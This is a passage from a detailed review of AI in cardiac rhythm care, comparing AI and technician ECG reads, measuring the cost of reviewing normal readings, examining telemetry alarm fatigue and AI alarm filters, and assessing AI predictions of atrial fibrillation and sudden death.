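The AI missed 3.2 of the roughly 182 diagnoses per 1,000 patients that technicians got right, or 1.8%. If it missed the same share of the diagnoses that technicians overlooked, both would have missed about 0.8 diagnoses per 1,000 patients. This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that the AI's misses and the technicians' misses were unrelated, and in the English general practices the two were related. Only an expert review of recordings with no findings could establish the real number.

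The technicians used an older program, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that different software might have changed the technicians' results. However, unlike the AI, the technicians knew the patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring. The results apply to this version of the AI and to a two-lead recorder, so a clinic that uses a single-lead patch from another company cannot assume the same figures.

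Medicalgorithmics, a Warsaw company, makes both DeepRhythmAI and the recorder. It supplied the technology, data curation and statistical analyses, and it paid consulting fees to Johnson, who had designed the study before receiving them. Current and former employees wrote the script that chose the strips. As safeguards, the steering committee included no employees, the panels did not know the AI's answers, and the company did not suggest changes to the draft. But the AI's code is proprietary and the company holds the data, so an independent group would have trouble repeating the work. A buyer should ask for results from a study that the vendor did not run.

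### What it costs to review normal readings

In HartWacht, a Dutch monitoring programme, specialised nurses supervised by a cardiologist checked every recording within 48 hours. The patients had palpitations, a known arrhythmia, or episodes of collapse or near-collapse. When they felt symptoms, they placed their fingers on a KardiaMobile, a handheld single-lead recorder whose software labels the rhythm.

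*Can eHealth programs for cardiac arrhythmias be scaled-up* (Slaats, Blok and colleagues, 2023) used these checks to measure how often reviewing "normal" readings changed the result. The software had called 66,786 recordings normal, and staff reclassified 266 of them: 187 as AF or atrial flutter, 62 as other arrhythmias and 17 as unreadable. Staff therefore read about 250 of these recordings for each one they reclassified.

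The 266 recordings came from 104 patients. For 83 of them, another recording had correctly shown the arrhythmia, so the error made little difference. That leaves 21 patients, or one for every 3,180 normal readings. If a nurse needs half a minute per reading, finding each of those patients would take more than 26 hours.

Checking the software's "possible AF" readings was a much better use of time. About one in six were wrong (3,312 of 20,030), so a nurse working at the same speed would find an error every three minutes. In most of these errors, extra beats had interrupted a normal rhythm, which also misled the older programs in Sweden.

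Slaats and colleagues conclude that staff could stop checking normal readings, which would cut their workload by 64%, but should continue to check possible AF. In a smaller study, *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, staff reviewed every recording that 35 patients had made with a similar device and found no AF in those the software had classified as normal.

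The figure of 266 may be too low because the nurses could see the software's labels, and automation bias may have led them to accept some wrong ones. Slaats and colleagues tested for this by having two cardiologists read a random selection without the labels, and the agreement was strong.

The second, stronger reason is that the researchers excluded 7,437 recordings that staff had classified as "other", reasoning that such recordings would always need a manual check. But a clinic that no longer reads recordings the software labels normal cannot know which of them its staff would have called "other". If the software had labelled just 5% of the excluded recordings normal, that would add 372 recordings and more than double the total.

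Whether errors are caught also depends on how patients use the device. HartWacht's patients recorded repeatedly, so a second recording often corrected the first. Someone who makes a single recording at a screening event has no later recording to correct a false "normal", and the error may never be caught.

### When patients decide what gets reviewed

Some services let the person who made the recording decide what humans review. The best evidence on the consequences comes from China and concerns Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which people are born with an extra electrical connection between the atria and the ventricles. Impulses that travel through it reach the ventricles early, which shortens the PR interval and slurs the start of the QRS complex. Many people with the syndrome have no symptoms, but it can cause sudden death.

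*Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,566,626 recordings that 87,836 people made with portable devices. Users received the AI's result in a phone app and could then pay about 9 yuan for a cardiologist to review the recording. Several of the researchers work for Heart Voice Medical Technology, and the recordings came from the HeartVoice-ECG database.

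The AI reported the syndrome in 16,457 recordings. Users requested a review of only 12% of these, even though the app had just warned them of a heart condition. They requested a review of 1.3% of the other recordings, mostly because the AI had reported a different abnormality. The cardiologists confirmed 55 cases in total, and the AI had missed 30 of them.

The researchers took a random sample of 500 positive recordings that no user had asked about. Three cardiologists unanimously confirmed the syndrome in 28 (5.6%). That rate suggests that about 800 of all 14,473 such recordings showed the syndrome but never reached a cardiologist, compared with 25 confirmed after users requested a review. These are counts of recordings, so the number of people is smaller.

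Users were also poor at choosing which positive recordings to ask about. The cardiologists confirmed only 1.3% of the ones users chose, less than a quarter of the rate in the random sample. Huang and colleagues suggest that unclear traces, symptoms and other heart conditions prompted many of the requests.

They compared five ways of choosing recordings by the number a cardiologist would read to confirm one case:

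| Recordings reviewed | Recordings per confirmed case | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-positive | 18 | Random sample of unreviewed positives |
| AI-positive, on request | 79 | Actual reviews |
| Any, on request | 875 | Actual reviews |
| All | 1,104 | Estimate |
| All AI-negative | 1,538 | Estimate from requested reviews |

Reviewing every positive is more efficient than waiting for users to ask, but it would still leave out the cases the AI missed, which could be most of them. Huang and colleagues' estimates imply that the AI missed about 2,300 of 3,200 cases. That figure is shaky because it depends on the syndrome being as common in the negative recordings nobody asked about as in those users asked about. The same assumption was badly wrong for the positives, and the researchers did not check it for the negatives by reviewing a random sample.

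Watch owners send in few of their recordings too. American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) summarises a trial in which patients used a watch for a year after a procedure to treat AF. They made a median of 170 recordings each and sent a median of 1.9% for review, or about three per patient. This keeps the clinic's workload low and may be enough for someone who recognises their symptoms, but it is less suitable for AF that causes no symptoms.

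In EQUAL, a Dutch trial of 437 people aged 65 or over, alerts from a smartwatch partly determined which recordings were reviewed. The watch checked the pulse in the background and could alert the wearer to an irregular rhythm. According to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, participants could record an ECG after an alert or when they felt symptoms. Epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026) reports that ECGs were reviewed remotely within 24 hours, and that six months of monitoring found new AF in 9.6% of participants, compared with 2.3% under standard care. The trial tested the watch and the review together, so it cannot show how much the review contributed.

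Services for watch owners also need a rule for recordings that the software does not classify. The meta-analysis *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* found that these made up 15% of recordings overall and 20% of those from Apple Watches. The Apple software gives no reading when the heart rate is above 150 or below 50 beats a minute, so a patient whose AF makes the heart race may get no diagnosis. Physicians can read most unclassified recordings. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* describes a study in which physician review reduced the share of unclassifiable Apple Watch recordings from 27.9% to 1.6%. A service that reviews only recordings labelled AF would miss that benefit.

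Better software may reduce the number of inconclusive results. AliveCor (2026), which sells the KardiaMobile, says that a partner's program gave 92% fewer of them than Apple's in a study of 296 people. This is a vendor's claim, and the reduction helps only if the readings that replace the inconclusive results are correct.

### Whether AI alone should do the first read

Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist at Weill Cornell, argued for universal review in a NewYork-Presbyterian release (2005), saying that overreading of the computer's rhythm diagnoses "remains mandatory". He and his colleagues had checked 4,297 consecutive 12-lead ECGs and revised the computer's rhythm statement in 13.2%. Pacemakers caused almost half of the errors. The program had also labeled 10% of abnormal rhythms normal, so a hospital that reviewed only readings labeled abnormal would have missed them.

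That study used an older rule-based program, and newer software can do better. In HartWacht, the KardiaMobile software classified about 1% of the AF and flutter recordings as normal, although Slaats and colleagues had excluded those it could not classify. A cardiologist at Kligfield's hospital could also look at the whole of a ten-second trace, an advantage that no ambulatory service has.

The argument for using AI alone starts from a point that Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) make in a post, that a missed arrhythmia may never come to light, while the cardiologist who receives the report can correct a false finding. Technicians are also scarce, and patients wait for results. If AI misses far fewer arrhythmias than technicians do, requiring a technician to scan the recording could harm patients.

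Under direct-to-physician reporting, a physician confirms every arrhythmia that the AI selects, as Kligfield's rule would require. The two positions differ over the hours in which the AI found nothing. In the usual chain, physicians do not read those hours either but rely on a technician's scan, which missed about a fifth of the critical diagnoses in DRAI MARTINI. Someone who objects to AI-only first reading has to show that technicians would add something to the AI. The study provides little evidence of this, since technicians caught only about three diagnoses per 1,000 patients that the AI had missed.

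The argument for AI is weak where it assumes that physicians will correct the false findings. In the studies of 12-lead ECGs, physicians left between 15% and 47% of false AF readings uncorrected. If the same range applied here, replacing technicians with AI would add between two and six uncorrected false diagnoses of AF per 1,000 patients, alongside about ten additional correct ones. That would still be a gain, but smaller than expected from the sensitivities, and some patients would take anticoagulants they don't need.

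Johnson and colleagues also defend the AI's safety with a benchmark for blood tests. Guidelines accept a single blood test for ruling out major cardiac events if its negative predictive value is at least 99% and its PPV at least 70%, and the AI averaged 99.9% and 71.3%. Meeting this benchmark is weak evidence of safety, because the technicians also met it, with 99.1% and 82.7%, despite all the arrhythmias they missed. The AI's PPV also fell below 70% for pauses, complete heart block and ventricular tachycardia when each was considered separately.

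More diagnoses may not mean better health, either. *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation* (2025), which presents AMALFI's main results, reports that after two and a half years doctors had recorded AF in 6.8% of the people offered a patch and 5.4% of the others, but 2.7% of the first group and 2.5% of the second had had a stroke. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, and its participants had no known AF, unlike many patients whose doctors order monitoring. El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026), in *From wrist to heart*, find little research showing that better detection with wearable and portable devices improves patients' outcomes or saves health systems work.

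Current evidence strongly supports using AI as the first reader of long recordings where a study has tested that particular AI and recorder. The evidence for sending its findings straight to a physician is weaker. One compromise is to have technicians classify the software's findings first, as they did in AMALFI. At DeepRhythmAI's rates, a technician who checked only the reports of ventricular tachycardia, long pauses and complete heart block would review about 84 per 1,000 patients, of which 40 would be false. The physician would then see fewer false alarms for the most dangerous rhythms. The technician might also reject some true findings, but a clinic could limit this risk by letting technicians mark findings as doubtful without letting them delete any.

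## Reviewing rhythm alarms in hospital as they happen

A telemetry alarm concerns a rhythm the patient may be in at that moment. Reviewing it is therefore more urgent than reviewing a two-week recording, which no one reads until it is over and in which a doubtful finding can wait for a second opinion. In ventricular fibrillation, for instance, the ventricles quiver and pump no blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and needs an electric shock within minutes.

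### From the monitor to the nurse

The bedside monitor analyses the ECG continuously and raises an alarm when the rhythm meets a rule. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe the rules used in the adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). About five or six seconds without a QRS complex set off an asystole alarm, and six ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or more set off a ventricular tachycardia alarm. Alarms ranged from three repeated beeps for a crisis to a silent message on the screen.

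In the hospital described in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*, a wired network also carries the monitor's data to a central station, which displays many patients at once. Some hospitals staff this station with monitor watchers, often technicians without clinical training, who look at the trace and call the nurse. But *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* reports that many hospitals don't staff the station full-time because of the cost, and that nurses are usually too far away to read the display.

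Watchers can also work off site, as they do at the Cleveland Clinic. According to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, they gave accurate early notice in 79% of the emergencies that activated the hospital's response team. About 42% of their notifications concerned loose leads and similar interruptions, which can be as important as notifications about rhythm. At UCSF, for example, the monitor stopped detecting any arrhythmias, including lethal ones, if noise on the trace lasted too long.

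A watcher judges the alarm from the trace alone, while a nurse in the room can check whether the patient is awake and has a pulse. But the nurse may see less of the ECG. UCSF's monitors recorded seven leads and displayed two. A patient brushing their teeth could produce a pattern like ventricular tachycardia in six leads and leave the seventh clean. The clean lead was often not on the screen, so the nurse had to print all seven to see it.

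### How many alarms are false

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm on 77 beds during March 2013. The 381,560 audible alarms, which included those for oxygen, breathing and blood pressure, averaged 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six rhythm types, using all seven leads and, where necessary, the pulse and pressure signals. They found 88.8% of the alarms false, but the share varied widely between types:

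| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause of 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular rhythm at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular rhythm at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 96.7% |

A single patient produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure may be a poor guide to other units. This patient's QRS complexes were small in the limb leads, and the monitor kept failing to count them, although a chest lead showed them clearly. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one lead showed QRS complexes that the monitor could have used.

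Monitor settings caused many more alarms. One patient with persistent AF had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the AF alarm, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Both problems can be fixed without AI.

Most true alarms did not require treatment either. In one patient, an implanted device ended all 334 episodes of ventricular tachycardia. Among the other 168 true alarms for this rhythm, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 were about one in 300 of the unit's ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding that patient's 334. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would eliminate most of the other alarms, but Drew and colleagues reject this because all 12 episodes were cardiac arrests.

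Newer counts are narrower. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, an average of one every 30 seconds in the two larger ones, but did not separate true alarms from false. In VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals, 71% were false. This is lower than UCSF's 86.8%, but it doesn't show that monitors have improved, because VTaC leaves out alarms that its experts could not label with confidence. In *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) still cite earlier studies that put the false share at nearly nine in ten.

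### Whether false alarms slow the response

Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness after many false or unimportant alarms. It drew public attention in the United States in 2010, when newspapers reported the death of a monitored patient. The monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

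In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for the effect by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

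In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the medians showed no steady rise (9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes), but the time nurses took to answer three quarters of the alarms rose from 18 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms to 58 minutes after 80 or more.

The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse may be slow because another patient needs attention. The top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. The results also provide little evidence about dangerous rhythms, because just five of the 2,445 alarms for clinical conditions were for a critical arrhythmia, and all five were false.

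A later video study at the same hospital suggests that nurses respond to those alarms differently. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports a response time of 1.2 minutes for lethal arrhythmia alarms and 10.4 minutes for others. Responses slowed by 15% with each hour of the shift. About 0.5% of the alarms needed action, and the slow responses put none of the 100 patients in danger. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important".

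The Swedish emergency staff similarly distinguished between alarms by severity, confirming high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132, though confirming an alarm may mean only silencing it. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed their response to high-severity alarms by one second, while about five extra an hour slowed their response to low-severity alarms by the same amount.

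Staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day therefore seem to prioritize them sensibly, at least in these hospitals. The risk is that they rely partly on the monitor's own severity grades. Staff in Sweden took almost 15 minutes or longer to confirm a quarter of the low-severity alarms, so a patient whose dangerous rhythm gets a low grade could wait that long too.

### How AI filters work and how well they do

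An AI filter checks an alarm before it sounds. When the signal meets the monitor's alarm rule, a neural network analyses the last few seconds of signal and estimates the probability that the alarm is true. If the probability is below a cut-off, the alarm stays silent. The network usually receives a pulse signal from a finger clip or an arterial line as well as the ECG, because toothbrushing can look like ventricular tachycardia on the ECG while the pulse continues normally.

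*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) builds on this difference. During training, the network must also reproduce a plausible arterial pressure wave, which penalises ECG patterns that come from noise. Using only the ten seconds before each VTaC alarm, it scored 85.1 out of 100, five points above the previous best result the paper cites.

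That score is hard to translate into patient safety. It counts a suppressed true alarm as five errors and a false alarm let through as one, so a filter that suppresses one more true alarm for ventricular tachycardia can make up for it by removing five more false alarms. A hospital needs to know separately how many true alarms the filter suppresses and how many false alarms it lets through.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, describe a filter that sorts alarms into three groups to keep, suppress or defer for review. On a test set of 482 VTaC alarms, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the true ones. A looser setting suppressed 87.4% of the false alarms but also suppressed about 9% of the true ones.

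The 1.5% is based on very few cases. Syed and Yasaei trained the model three times, and the versions lost two, three and one of the 137 true alarms. With two losses in 137, the real rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The filter did worse under the same safety limit in their larger internal test, which used all 5,037 alarms and a slightly different model. It suppressed 57.3% of the false alarms and lost 4.5% of the true ones.

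The filter also did worse without a usable pulse signal. In the internal test, about 7.5% of the alarms it suppressed in such cases were true, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were available. These cases made up only 6% of the total, so a hospital could let all of their alarms sound without adding many false ones.

Both evaluations were retrospective, and Syed and Yasaei state that "nothing here is validated for bedside use". Replaying stored alarms can show which ones a filter would have silenced, but not whether nurses would respond faster to the remaining alarms.

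Filters for implanted heart monitors are more developed. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* describes one in routine use that hides episodes of AF and pauses from clinicians if the AI tags them as false. Studies cited in *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* found that such filters removed 41.6% to 72.6% of false alerts and kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true atrial alerts. Hiding a true alert is more dangerous in hospital, where a patient in ventricular tachycardia may die before another alarm sounds. Clinics review alerts from implanted monitors after the event, and a patient with AF will often have another episode that gets through the filter.

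### An illustrative case

Suppose a unit has 1,000 rhythm alarms, of which 100 are true, and installs a filter that removes 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones. These numbers are hypothetical.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that sound | 100 | 99 |
| False alarms that sound | 900 | 180 |
| PPV | 10% | 35% |
| True alarms that nobody hears | 0 | 1 |

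The nurses now answer 279 alarms instead of 1,000, and about one in three is real, up from one in ten. However, nobody is alerted to one of the real events.

The filter could still benefit patients even if it removes one of 100 true alarms. Suppose alarm fatigue makes nurses respond too late to five of the 100, and a quieter unit reduces this to two. The filter then prevents three late responses but loses one true alarm. If nurses already respond in time to nearly every dangerous rhythm, as the Philadelphia results suggest they might, the filter can prevent few late responses and still loses that alarm. Only a bedside trial could show which scenario is closer to what happens in practice.

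The severity of the lost event also matters. At UCSF's volume of 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms a month, a filter that lost 1.5% of them would silence two or three a month. Most would be for brief runs that needed no treatment. But if the filter lost the same share of long and short runs, it would silence an alarm for the start of a cardiac arrest about every six months. A filter that uses only the ten seconds before the alarm cannot determine how long the rhythm will last.

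A vendor's safety guarantee may sound stricter than it is. Syed and Yasaei's limit allows up to 5% of suppressed alarms to be true, but they warn that this is different from suppressing up to 5% of true alarms. In the illustrative case, a filter could silence 37 of the 100 true alarms along with the 720 false ones and still meet the limit, because 37 is 4.9% of the 757 silenced alarms.

### Overseeing alarms that never sound

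A nurse can check the patient and dismiss a false alarm, but even an attentive nurse with no automation bias cannot overrule the filter when it suppresses an alarm, because nobody at the bedside knows the alarm existed. People can oversee the filter only before it goes live or afterwards, by reviewing stored records.

Before switching on the filter, a hospital has to decide which alarms it may suppress. Filtering ventricular fibrillation alarms would bring little benefit, since two thirds of them at UCSF were true, and a mistake could be fatal. The hospital should also ask whether the filter checks again if the rhythm continues, and whether a suppressed alarm disappears or becomes a silent message on the screen. A message would give the nurse some chance of noticing that a true alarm had been suppressed.

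The hospital can then run the filter for a while without letting it silence any alarms, and compare its decisions with those of experts. Syed and Yasaei estimate that reliably confirming their 5% limit would take about 4,000 labelled alarms if the hospital compared 885 settings, and fewer if it compared only a handful. UCSF's 77 beds produced nearly 4,000 ventricular tachycardia alarms in a month, but experts would have to review each one.

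Once the filter is in use, the hospital needs to keep the suppressed alarms with their traces. Reading a random sample is an inefficient way to find suppressed true events when they are as rare as in the illustrative case, where a reviewer would go through 721 suppressed alarms to find the one true event. A quicker method is to check, after every cardiac arrest or emergency call on a monitored unit, whether the filter suppressed an alarm in the preceding minutes. This would miss patients who recovered on their own, so the hospital still needs some random sampling.

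### What monitoring standards ask of staff

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* traces the goal to deaths that the Commission and the FDA attributed to alarm fatigue. From 2016, the goal also required hospitals to have written policies on alarm settings, who may change them or switch alarms off, and who must respond, and to train staff in those policies. It set no maximum response time or share of false alarms.

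The American Heart Association's practice standards list which patients should have telemetry. Hospitals often monitor others too, which adds alarms without much benefit. In *A Multimodal Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Non-ICU Telemetry Overutilization*, Al Janabi, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this overuse at a community hospital in Pennsylvania by making telemetry orders expire at noon on the second day and teaching junior doctors the Association's criteria. Monitoring fewer patients means fewer false alarms and, unlike filtering, doesn't silence any alarms for the patients who stay on the monitor.

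Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, find no minimum staffing requirement for the central monitoring station, where one person may watch patients from several units. If that person is away or busy with another emergency, an alarm can go unanswered. They recommend a designated backup, automatic escalation to another clinician if nobody responds within a set time, and regular audits of response times. They have not tested these measures together, but a hospital can check its own escalation path by triggering a test alarm and timing how long a nurse takes to reach the bed.

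The Commission's requirements predate AI filters, but a filter's cut-off is in effect an alarm setting. A hospital that restricts who may raise a patient's heart rate limit has at least as much reason to restrict who may change the cut-off, because the cut-off affects every patient on the unit.

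## Acting on predictions that the trace cannot confirm

A nurse can check a telemetry alarm by looking at the patient, and a physician who doubts a printed diagnosis of AF can look for P waves. Neither check works for a prediction. If the software estimates a patient's risk of AF at 12%, a trace in sinus rhythm cannot show whether that estimate is correct.

Doctors already act on results they cannot verify by eye, such as the blood level of troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. One of the 12 Stockholm physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) compared AI predictions to this test. But a laboratory can check its analyser the same day on samples of known concentration, whereas checking a risk score for AF takes months or years and requires many patients. Nobody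 knows at the time of the review which scores are wrong, so the uncorrected-error rate has no direct equivalent for these predictions.

### How a network finds signs of AF in a normal trace

Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, and a ten-second ECG can easily miss it. In people who develop it, the atria may stretch and scar, and their muscle cells may enlarge. In *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) reasoned that these changes should alter the ECG slightly even while the rhythm is normal, and that a neural network could learn the pattern.

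The study used 649,931 ECGs in sinus rhythm from 180,922 patients of the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Patients counted as positive if any of their ECGs there had shown AF or atrial flutter, and as negative if none had and their records contained no diagnosis code for AF. Each ECG entered the network as a grid of eight leads by 5,000 measurements (the other four leads can be calculated from those eight). Filters moved along each lead to detect shapes and timings, a later layer combined the leads, and the last layer gave a probability of AF.

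The researchers then tested the network on 36,280 of these patients, whom they had excluded from training. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.87, which means that it scores a randomly chosen patient with AF higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 87% of the time. At the chosen cut-off, sensitivity was 79.0% and specificity, the share of people without AF whom the network left unflagged, was 79.5%. AF was on record for 8.4% of these patients, so the PPV works out at about 26%. Some of the apparently false flags may have been right, because the negative group probably included people with unrecorded AF.

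For more than half of the positive patients in the study, the test ECG was taken within a week of the first ECG that showed AF. The study is often described as predicting AF, but it mainly shows that a network can recognize people who already have intermittent AF, and it is weaker evidence about AF that starts years later.

It is unclear which features of the ECG the network responds to. Other teams had tried single features, such as the length of the PR interval, and found them too weak to be useful alone. Attia and colleagues also mention an ultrasound study in which nearly a quarter of patients had fibrillation in the left atrial appendage, a small pouch on the left atrium, while the surface ECG appeared to show sinus rhythm. In some cases, the network might be detecting faint signs of AF that is already there.

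### What the BEAGLE trial found

*Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022) reports on BEAGLE, a study that tested whether the Mayo algorithm could help doctors choose whom to monitor. The researchers recruited 1,003 Americans, with a mean age of 74, who had risk factors for stroke and no known AF. The algorithm used an ECG from each person's routine care to sort them into high-risk and low-risk groups, and both groups wore a monitor for up to 30 days.

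| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 633 | 370 |
| New AF on the monitor | 48 (7.6%) | 6 (1.6%) |
| People monitored per new case | 13 | 62 |
| New AF over about ten months, participants | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| New AF over about ten months, matched people in usual care | 3.6% | 0.9% |

The last two rows help separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of the score. Taking part in the trial nearly tripled the rate of diagnosis in both groups, although the difference in the low-risk group could be due to chance. The algorithm contributed by picking out a group in which AF was about four times as common, so each monitor was more likely to detect it.

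BEAGLE was not randomized. Its comparison group came from eligible people who had not enrolled, and people who agree to wear a monitor for a month may differ from them in ways that matching cannot correct for.

For every 100 high-risk participants, about seven more were diagnosed with AF than under usual care. The trial's main outcome was new diagnoses, so whether these prevented any strokes is unknown. Peter Noseworthy, who led the trial, acknowledged in Healio's *AI-guided, targeted screening can detect undiagnosed AF in high-risk adults* (2022) that AF found by screening may not carry the same risk as AF that brings a patient to a doctor. In AMALFI, the British patch trial, screening later found more AF than usual care did, but the number of strokes was almost the same in both groups. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* (Mrak, Naji and Dinevski,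 2026), which reviewed the literature up to November 2025, found only three prospective studies and little evidence on strokes or deaths.

A smaller study from Shimizu in Japan, *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, shows how easily results can change when there are few new cases. Seven days of monitoring found AF in 11 of 362 people. The odds of AF were about nine times higher in people the AI had not classed as low risk, but that group included people whose ECG was not in sinus rhythm, to whom the score did not apply. Without them, the odds were about five times higher, and the result was compatible with no difference.

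Companies now sell this kind of software. Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI algorithm identifies hidden AF cases in screening study* reports that Anumana, a health technology company, holds a licence for the Mayo algorithm. In June 2024 the FDA cleared another product, Tempus ECG-AF, which looks for signs that a patient may have AF within the next 12 months. It is indicated for people aged 65 or over with no known AF, no pacemaker or implanted defibrillator, and no heart surgery in the previous 30 days, but not as a stand-alone diagnosis. BEAGLE did not test this product, so a buyer cannot assume it would find as much AF as the Mayo algorithm did.

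### How many flags are right

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 2% of a clinic's patients will go on to develop AF, and that the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients:

- Patients who will develop AF: 1,000 × 2% = 20
- Correct flags: 20 × 80% = 16
- False flags: 980 × 20% = 196
- All flags: 16 + 196 = 212

The PPV is 16 out of 212, or 7.5%. A flagged patient's risk is almost four times the clinic average, but more than nine in ten flagged patients will not develop AF. At this prevalence, the Mayo network's PPV would fall from 26% to about 7%.

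Clinicians could not rule out the 196 false flags by rereading the traces, because all 212 ECGs may look normal. Putting every flagged patient on anticoagulants would cause a major bleed in about six to eight of the 196 falsely flagged patients in the first year, assuming 3 to 4 major bleeds per 100 people a year.

A stricter cut-off changes the mix of correct and incorrect predictions. The second column below assumes a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, a plausible trade-off for the same software.

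| | 80% / 80% | 50% / 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 212 | 59 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 10 |
| False flags | 196 | 49 |
| PPV | 7.5% | 17% |
| Future AF missed | 4 | 10 |

### Predicting sudden death

A patient at high risk of a lethal ventricular rhythm can receive an implantable defibrillator, which detects the rhythm and delivers a shock. Doctors choose these patients largely by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. This measure misses many people who die suddenly with a normal ejection fraction, and it selects many who never benefit from the device. About two thirds of the defibrillators implanted in high-risk patients never have to deliver a shock, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Electrical Signal in the Heart*.

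In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University published MAARS, a model for people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that affects one in 200 to 500 people. It combines magnetic resonance images of heart scarring with the patient's medical records and test reports. The team used 553 patients to develop and validate it and 284 from elsewhere to test it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm identifies patients at risk of sudden cardiac arrest*.

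News reports made the results sound better than they were. Technology Networks' *AI Identifies Patients at High Risk of Sudden Cardiac Arrest* describes the model as 89% accurate and the clinical guidelines as accurate about half the time. The 89% appears to be the model's AUC of 0.89, which *From Molecules to Machines* gives for the internal test. An AUC measures how well the model ranks patients. It does not mean that 89% of the patients flagged would die suddenly, or that 89% of predictions were right. The AUC was 0.81 in patients from outside the development group.

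A similar drop occurred with SSCAR, an earlier model that used images of scars in hearts damaged by poor blood supply. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* reports that its concordance index, a related measure of ranking, was 0.83 in the internal test and 0.74 in an independent test. A hospital that buys such a model should expect results closer to 0.74, or worse if its scanners or patients differ.

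The Johns Hopkins team planned further tests, but no prospective trial of MAARS seems to have appeared. NIH's *Researchers develop innovative model for risk assessment for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (2026) describes a prospective study that followed people with the same disease and improved predictions by adding imaging and a blood marker to their clinical history. That study developed a different model, so it does not show whether MAARS works in practice.

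A model published in *Nature* in June 2026 predicts the risk of sudden cardiac death from an ECG alone. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues trained it on more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 Swedish patients, matched to death certificates. It flagged about 2.2% of patients as high risk, according to Scientific American. SciTechDaily reports that the rate of sudden cardiac death was 7% a year in the flagged group, compared with 4.6% among people at high risk by ejection fraction. Many of the flagged patients would not have counted as high risk under existing criteria.

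At 7% a year, 93 of every 100 flagged patients would not die suddenly within the year. If the rate stayed the same and nobody died of anything else, about 30 of the 100 would die suddenly within five years. That risk is serious, but it does not show that a defibrillator would help them, because the trials that support these devices mostly chose patients by ejection fraction. Patient Care Online (2026) concludes that the findings should not yet change practice and calls for prospective and randomized trials.

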